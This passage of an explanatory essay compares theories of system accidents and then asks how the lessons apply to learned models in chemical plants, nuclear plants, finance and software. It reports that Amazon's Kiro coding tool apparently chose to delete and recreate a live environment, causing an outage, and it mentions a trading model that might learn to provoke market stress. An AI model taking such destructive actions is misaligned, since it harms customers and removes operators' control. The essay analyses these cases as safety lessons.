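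More optimistic researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied "high-reliability organisations", such as US air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed these organisations' good records to constant attention to possible failures, learning from mistakes, backup equipment and people, and trust in experienced front-line staff, who may need to work around a bad rule in a crisis.

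The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that both sides wrongly assume accidents start with something breaking. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's legs normally produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had done what its designers specified.

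Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers and managers must identify the conditions a system must never violate and make sure something enforces each one. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of what is happening, and accidents often follow when that model is wrong.

Bayer's explosion and Cloudflare's November outage differ enough to be a useful test of all three explanations. Bayer's staff had bypassed known safeguards in a dangerous plant, while Cloudflare's engineers responded quickly to a fault that was hard to recognise.

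Perrow's account fits the Cloudflare outage well. A change to database permissions produced a bad file for a bot detector, the file spread within minutes and disabled websites, and engineers at first suspected an attack. His account fits the Bayer accident less well, because the designers had foreseen the runaway reaction and provided a procedure and an interlock to prevent it. Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from those that follow a foreseeable sequence, and Bayer's was mainly the second kind. The empty centrifuge, which misled the operators, is closer to an unexpected interaction.

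Even the Cloudflare outage wasn't inevitable. Keeping the previous file would have loosened the coupling and avoided most of the harm. Leveson and colleagues object more generally that Perrow concentrated on adding backups, when engineers can also simplify a design, separate its parts or remove the hazard. They add that his ratings don't match accident records. Airliners, which he rated as complex and tightly coupled, rarely crash, while mining, which he rated much lower, has a long history of deaths. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

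Bayer lacked several of the habits that high-reliability research recommends. Staff didn't review worrying laboratory results, and the company had 48 unresolved safety items. But its front-line operators had plenty of freedom, and they used it to bypass the interlock because doing so had worked before. Giving them more freedom could have made the plant more dangerous. Leveson and colleagues note that people can usually tell only afterwards whether breaking a rule was wise.

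Cloudflare poses another problem for this theory. Its engineers began investigating within four minutes, the company published detailed accounts of its mistakes, and it had gone more than six years without a comparable outage. Yet it had another serious outage 17 days later. A supporter could reply that a truly reliable organisation would have postponed the minor change that caused the second outage. But if any failure disqualifies an organisation, no failure can count as evidence against the theory. Dulac and colleagues criticise one of the field's definitions for being too easy to meet. It counts the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't, so almost any surviving company could meet it.

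They also argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart. Its good record may therefore be due more to loose coupling than to culture.

On aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but this authority covers only the safer choice. Bayer had almost the reverse arrangement, since operators could easily remove a protection. Companies could follow the carriers' example by letting many people stop a system and very few bypass its safeguards, but this works only where stopping is safe. Leveson and colleagues describe pilots who aborted landings at busy airports and came too close to planes taking off on crossing runways.

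Leveson's account fits both cases. At Bayer, the essential condition was that no waste should enter the vessel until it contained hot solvent. The heater made that condition hard to meet, operators could easily ignore it because of open logins, and neither the company's review nor the regulator corrected these problems. The operators also had the wrong model of the process, because they took an empty centrifuge to mean there was no methomyl. At Cloudflare, the database answered the query it received and the program enforced its size limit, but nothing enforced the broader condition that a fault in the bot detector must not stop web traffic.

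Almost any accident looks like a missing control once its cause is known, so a good fit with two past cases is only modest support for the method. A harder test would be to find the missing controls before an accident happens. Leveson and colleagues have tried this kind of analysis on NASA's plans for space exploration. In their simulation, pushing to finish sooner saved less than 2% of the schedule, because it created more rework, and it made the design much less safe. This result comes from the method's developers and their own model, so it is weaker evidence than a fall in real accidents would be.

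They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, but their view of protection systems also needs qualifying. Identical backups did fail together at Bellingham and Browns Ferry, but separate protection systems shut down all three reactors. Removing a hazard is better where possible, as when Bayer stopped storing MIC, but a nuclear plant can't remove the heat from its fuel.

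Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile Perrow with high-reliability research through "practical drift", in which daily work gradually departs from written procedure. The organisation seems safe until an unusual event suddenly requires people to follow the procedure again. This closely describes Bayer's bypassed interlock, but Cloudflare shows little sign of such drift, since the program's treatment of internal files was a design decision.

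*Machine Failing*, a study of military accidents, looks further back, to how armed forces buy software, and argues that contractors often hear from users too late to change the design. In 1991, a missile killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a timing error in the Patriot defence system. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The Bayer case shows that involving users early isn't enough. Operators there helped design the new screens and asked for better overviews, but the plant restarted before the overviews were ready.

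### Selection, hindsight and the missing count of successful updates

Updates caused about two-thirds of the incidents in the table, but updates were also one reason for choosing these cases, so the share doesn't apply to control systems in general. Broader counts give much lower figures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 control-system incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), 20% were due mainly to changes after the system entered service and 44% to an inadequate specification. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE's *Out of control* (2003) says the lessons still apply. In the FCA's data, changes caused 17% of the nearly 1,000 serious incidents that firms reported in 2019. Flawed specifications therefore probably matter more, and updates less, than these cases suggest.

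A change shortly before a failure can also be a coincidence. The firms in the FCA's sample made an average of 35,000 changes each in 2019, or about 96 a day, so every failure at such a firm follows a recent change, whatever caused it. Investigators traced most of the cases here step by step, which is much stronger evidence than timing, but the link between the database work and the slowdown at Bellingham is still circumstantial.

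To judge how risky updates are, researchers need to know how many went well. The FCA's review provides a rare partial count, finding that about 98.4% of changes caused no incident. This figure is approximate because the review gives 13,767 incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. The review covers only financial firms, and there seems to be no comparable public count for pipelines, chemical plants or self-driving cars.

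Near misses are just as hard to count. Browns Ferry and Hatch are on record largely because US nuclear plants must report a scram even when nobody is hurt, so the table may understate how often safeguards work outside nuclear power.

Hindsight makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 emails came from a system whose messages staff didn't normally read, and the pipe at Bellingham had survived dozens of valve closures. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a warning appears before 90% of accidents but also on 5% of ordinary days, and an accident happens on one day in 5,000. The chance that a given warning precedes an accident is then

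$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0002}{0.9 \times 0.0002 + 0.05 \times 0.9998} \approx 0.0036$$

That is about one warning in 280. Staff who ignored a warning would nearly always be right, but an investigator who studied only the accidents would conclude that they had missed an obvious sign. The remedy is to reduce the number of false warnings or connect the important ones to an automatic stop, since telling people to be more attentive doesn't change the odds that a warning is real.

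The judgements about safeguards have the same weakness, because it is easy to design a test for a fault you already know about. These judgements are most reliable where the company already used the safeguard elsewhere, as Citigroup did in New York, or where the safeguard didn't depend on knowing the cause, like a limit on Knight's total position. They are less reliable for a test that someone would have had to think of in advance, such as putting a dummy under a stopped Cruise taxi.

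## Whether the lessons hold for learned models

Engineers find it even harder to think of the right test in advance when nobody wrote the rule they are testing. Most of the failures described so far came from handwritten rules. But companies now use learned models in chemical plants, banks and cars, so it matters how much of the older experience still applies.

### What changes when nobody writes the rule

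The inlet valve at Olympic's Bayview terminal closed when the pressure passed 700 psi. An engineer can check such a rule with a few readings on either side of the limit, because the engineer can see from the rule that the valve's response changes only there. With a learned model, correct answers at two readings don't guarantee a correct answer between them.

Engineers often have no complete definition of the right answer either. Nobody can list everything that counts as a freeway construction zone, so they train the model on examples and then measure how often it is right on new ones. As with a staged rollout, they need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, and the result holds only for cases like those tested.

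Canada's, Britain's and America's nuclear regulators reached a similar conclusion in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). They wrote that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone can't give significant assurance of safety.

Repairs also work differently. A programmer corrects a handwritten rule by editing it. Engineers usually correct a learned model by training it further, which adjusts numbers (parameters) that the model also uses for other inputs. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output for input $x$ with parameters $\theta$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the error $L$ on input $x_1$ changes the output for another input $x_2$ by roughly

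$$\Delta f(x_2) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(x_2;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x_1;\theta)$$

One gradient measures how strongly each parameter affects the output for $x_2$, and the other measures how strongly it affects the error on $x_1$. Their product is rarely exactly zero, so extra training on traffic cones could slightly change how a car responds to cyclists.

A better average score can hide such changes. Suppose an old model makes 200 errors in 10,000 test cases and the retrained model makes 100. The retrained model might have corrected 140 of the old errors and introduced 40 new ones. Engineers need to count those 40 regressions separately.

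Handwritten software can also fail far from where someone changed it. Knight broke an unused function by moving a counter, and Waymo's new predictions triggered an older feature that sent taxis past school buses. But a programmer can search for every piece of code that uses a counter, while there is no equally reliable way to find every behaviour that depends on one parameter in a learned model.

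Learned models can also get worse even when nobody changes them. The three regulators distinguish data drift, in which the operating data stops resembling the training data, from model drift, in which the model stops matching the process it represents. A new pump or a different raw material could cause either. Such a change can also make a PID controller perform worse, but an engineer knows what each of its three constants does and can retune them.

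### What stays the same

Cloudflare's bot detector used a learned model, but a file with too many entries caused the company's November 2025 outage. In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg, and it discarded her earlier positions each time because of an ordinary design choice. Checks on the connections between parts are just as useful when one part is a learned model.

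Version control still matters, but a learned model's version includes its training data and the code that prepares its inputs, as well as its parameters. If engineers switched a tank reading from a percentage to a total quantity, as Bayer did on its operators' screens, a model trained on percentages might misread every value without reporting an error. If a model keeps learning in service, engineers can return to an earlier version only if they saved a copy.

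Output limits carry over best. If a model recommends a valve position $\hat{u}$, a simple conventional program can pass on

$$u = \min\big(u_{\max},\ \max(u_{\min},\ \hat{u})\big)$$

The valve then stays within the limits whatever the model computes. The nuclear regulators recommend considering this arrangement because it lets people trust the system as a whole without trusting the model. The arrangement works only if every permitted position is safe. At Bayer, opening the feed valve was safe when the vessel held hot solvent and dangerous when it was empty and cold, so a fixed limit on the valve wouldn't have been enough.

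### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has let a learned model operate part of a chemical plant since 2022. The model controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of the rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

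The control-equipment company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm in 2018, according to Yokogawa (2022). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and learns which actions raise its total score. A simplified score for this column might be

$$r_t = -\left(a\,e_t^2 + b\,s_t\right)$$

where $e_t$ is the error in the liquid level, $s_t$ is the steam used, and engineers choose the weights $a$ and $b$. If they make $b$ too large, the program will learn to save steam by letting the level wander. A wrong weight is a design flaw much like a wrong rule, though it is harder to spot because its effect appears only after training. A professor at the Nara institute, quoted by Yokogawa (2023), called the design of this score the key to reinforcement learning.

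ENEOS introduced the model in stages. It learned on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers trained it further if they couldn't explain its behaviour. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and entered the ones they accepted by hand. After that, the model controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the model off. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said the model "was never the only safety barrier".

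The model's first long test, in January and February 2022, lasted 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. Over the following year, the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, and by 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems attributed to the model, according to Sakura.

All these results come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The steam saving is relative to operators working by hand, so it doesn't show how the model compares with a better conventional controller. How well the model works after changes to the plant is also somewhat uncertain. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model remained in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new version began operating in April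 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns.

Four years without a problem are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one problem every 16 months. The record is good evidence that the model is useful, but weak evidence about rare failures. ENEOS can accept that uncertainty because its interlocks don't depend on the model.

### AI tools at US nuclear plants

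US nuclear plants now use AI widely for paperwork. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that AI tools were available this year at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and were used at most of them. The two main suppliers' language models send their output to people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

One of these tools, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), became available to the whole North American fleet in August. Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), says it uses industry documents to answer questions, cites the records it used, and finds reports of similar problems at other plants. An earlier tool from the same company searches the records of the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* describes that tool as using retrieval-augmented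 generation, in which a program first finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Burkett's *AI at work* (2025) reports that employees at Southern Nuclear, which runs Hatch, have built AI agents for jobs such as reviewing plant performance.

The NRC doesn't describe any ban on AI, so the industry's caution and general licensing rules seem to be what limits AI to paperwork and keeps it out of plant controls. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) quotes a nuclear engineer who said that the industry won't let AI "take control" of reactors. An NRC spokesperson told Communications of the ACM, in *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, that the agency hadn't received any requests to use AI in activities it regulates.

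Even a tool that only gives advice can affect a reactor. In an example from the three regulators, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down. Document assistants carry a similar but smaller risk. Their citations help an engineer check an answer, but they don't show whether the tool missed an important report.

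Developers are planning tools that work closer to the controls. Atomic Canyon aimed to start testing a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026, and Nuclearn (2026), the other main supplier, plans to use simulator data to help operators make decisions. Idaho National Laboratory is working with the chipmaker NVIDIA to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026).

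### Trading and credit

Financial firms use learned models more directly in their decisions, though usually with some human involvement. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

Credit scoring shows how drift can cost money. Suppose a lender earns £8 in interest on a £100 loan that the borrower repays, and loses £60 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability $p$, the expected profit is

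$$8(1-p) - 60p$$

A model trained in good years might estimate $p$ at 8%, which gives a profit of about £2.60. If a recession raises the true figure to 15%, the same loan loses about £2.20 on average. The lender would keep approving such loans until someone noticed the rise in defaults, which can take months.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee analysed the dangers to the wider financial system in April 2025. If many lenders rely on similar models, a shared weakness could lead them all to misjudge the same risk, much as one software fault can affect a fleet of taxis. Trading models might also take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. The committee also considered whether a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about.

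The analysis didn't create new rules on testing, updates or human override. UK rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Cancelling orders this way works the same for a learned model as for Knight's router, but it can't correct thousands of loans a lender has already made. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' wait-and-see approach and called for stress tests designed around AI.

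### What the official guidance asks for

The main advice for industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment.

| | CISA and partners, December 2025 | Nuclear regulators, September 2024 |
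|---|---|---|
| Testing | Start on dedicated test equipment, move to realistic equipment outside the live plant, and only then test in production. | Test with data that the model didn't train on, and don't rely on tests alone. |
| Updates | Update models regularly, validate them in simulation first and watch for drift. | Watch for drift, and choose retraining data carefully because retraining can introduce new errors. |
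| Human override | Limit active control by AI without a person involved, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. | Plan how people will notice a fault, take over and later hand control back. |

CISA and its partners call their advice voluntary, and the nuclear regulators say theirs is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They also advise companies to send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in, an arrangement similar to the one-way link that Hatch lacked in 2008.

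Human override is weaker than it looks in the table. CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. ENEOS's operators used to adjust their column every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, they may need regular practice to take over safely.

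The NRC's web page on the subject, updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't list a replacement for the 2024 paper. The page now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI, including software that sorts event reports. A follow-up project with France and Germany deals with language tools for regulators, not plant control. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, the agency is also preparing an AI strategy for 2027 and beyond, and officials said its aim is mostly to save the agency's staff time.

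### When AI tools write or install the code

A program written by an AI tool is still an ordinary program that people can read and test. The danger is that these tools can produce changes faster than people can review them, and that some can act on live systems.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. A service that customers use to track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation. It blamed misconfigured access permissions, which it called user error, and said any tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. It also said that the outage affected only one service in one region, and that it had since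 made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

In March, the newspaper reported that Amazon's retail business had called a meeting of engineers after a series of outages, and that a briefing note had mentioned AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

Both accounts of the December outage can be true, because the permissions allowed the deletion and the tool chose to make it. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, whether a person or a tool made the change. But permissions that are adequate for an experienced engineer may be too broad for a tool that sometimes chooses a drastic repair and carries it out in seconds. Requiring a person to approve any deletion on a live system would be a sensible interlock for both engineers and tools.

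Broader evidence suggests that AI adoption modestly reduces software reliability. Google's DORA research programme, which surveys software professionals, estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, a measure based on how often changes fail or need rework. Its 2025 survey again linked AI adoption with less stable releases, although teams also delivered more software. These are associations in survey answers, so they don't prove that the tools caused the failures. DORA suggested that AI makes it easy to write large changes, which are riskier than small ones.

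The number of incidents also depends on how many changes a company makes. In the FCA's sample of financial firms, about 1.6% of changes caused incidents. If AI tools helped those firms make 50% more changes, that share would have to fall to about 1.1% to keep the number of incidents the same.

### Is existing safety practice enough?

The NRC's own work supports both answers. In October 2024 it finished a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. A month earlier, it had joined the Canadian and British regulators in writing that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. The three regulators added that standards for nuclear AI don't yet provide enough assurance where the consequences of failure are high.

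These positions are compatible. A rule can require a company to show that a change is safe, even if nobody yet knows how to show it for a learned model. Sakura and others who favour established practice would avoid the difficulty by putting conventional safeguards around the model, so that its failures don't matter much.

The earlier formula for reactor protection, $f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{demand}} \times p$, shows how much independent protection can reduce the evidence needed about a model. If a plant can tolerate one accident in 10,000 years, and its independent protection fails once in 1,000 demands, the model may cause a dangerous situation no more than once in ten years. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 30 years of operation without such a situation. Without the protection, it would take about 30,000 years. Engineers therefore still need some evidence about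 the model itself, even with good protection. Several plants could collect that evidence faster together, provided their conditions differ enough.

This approach suits ENEOS's column, where conventional instruments can measure a dangerous level or pressure. It works less well in a driverless car, because no comparable instrument can detect a pedestrian. Tests after the Tempe crash suggested that separate emergency braking systems help, but these also have to detect people and may use a learned model to do it. If that model and the car's main one were trained on similar data, both could miss the same person, a common-cause failure.

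For such tasks, the engineers who want new methods have the stronger case. They need ways to detect inputs unlike the training data, find errors that retraining introduces, and establish why a model made a particular decision. Tools that try to explain a model's decisions already exist, but CISA and its partners consider it unclear whether they are adequate for industrial plants. In 2024, the nuclear regulators thought agreed standards for nuclear AI were unlikely to be ready soon, and recommended starting from existing standards in the meantime.
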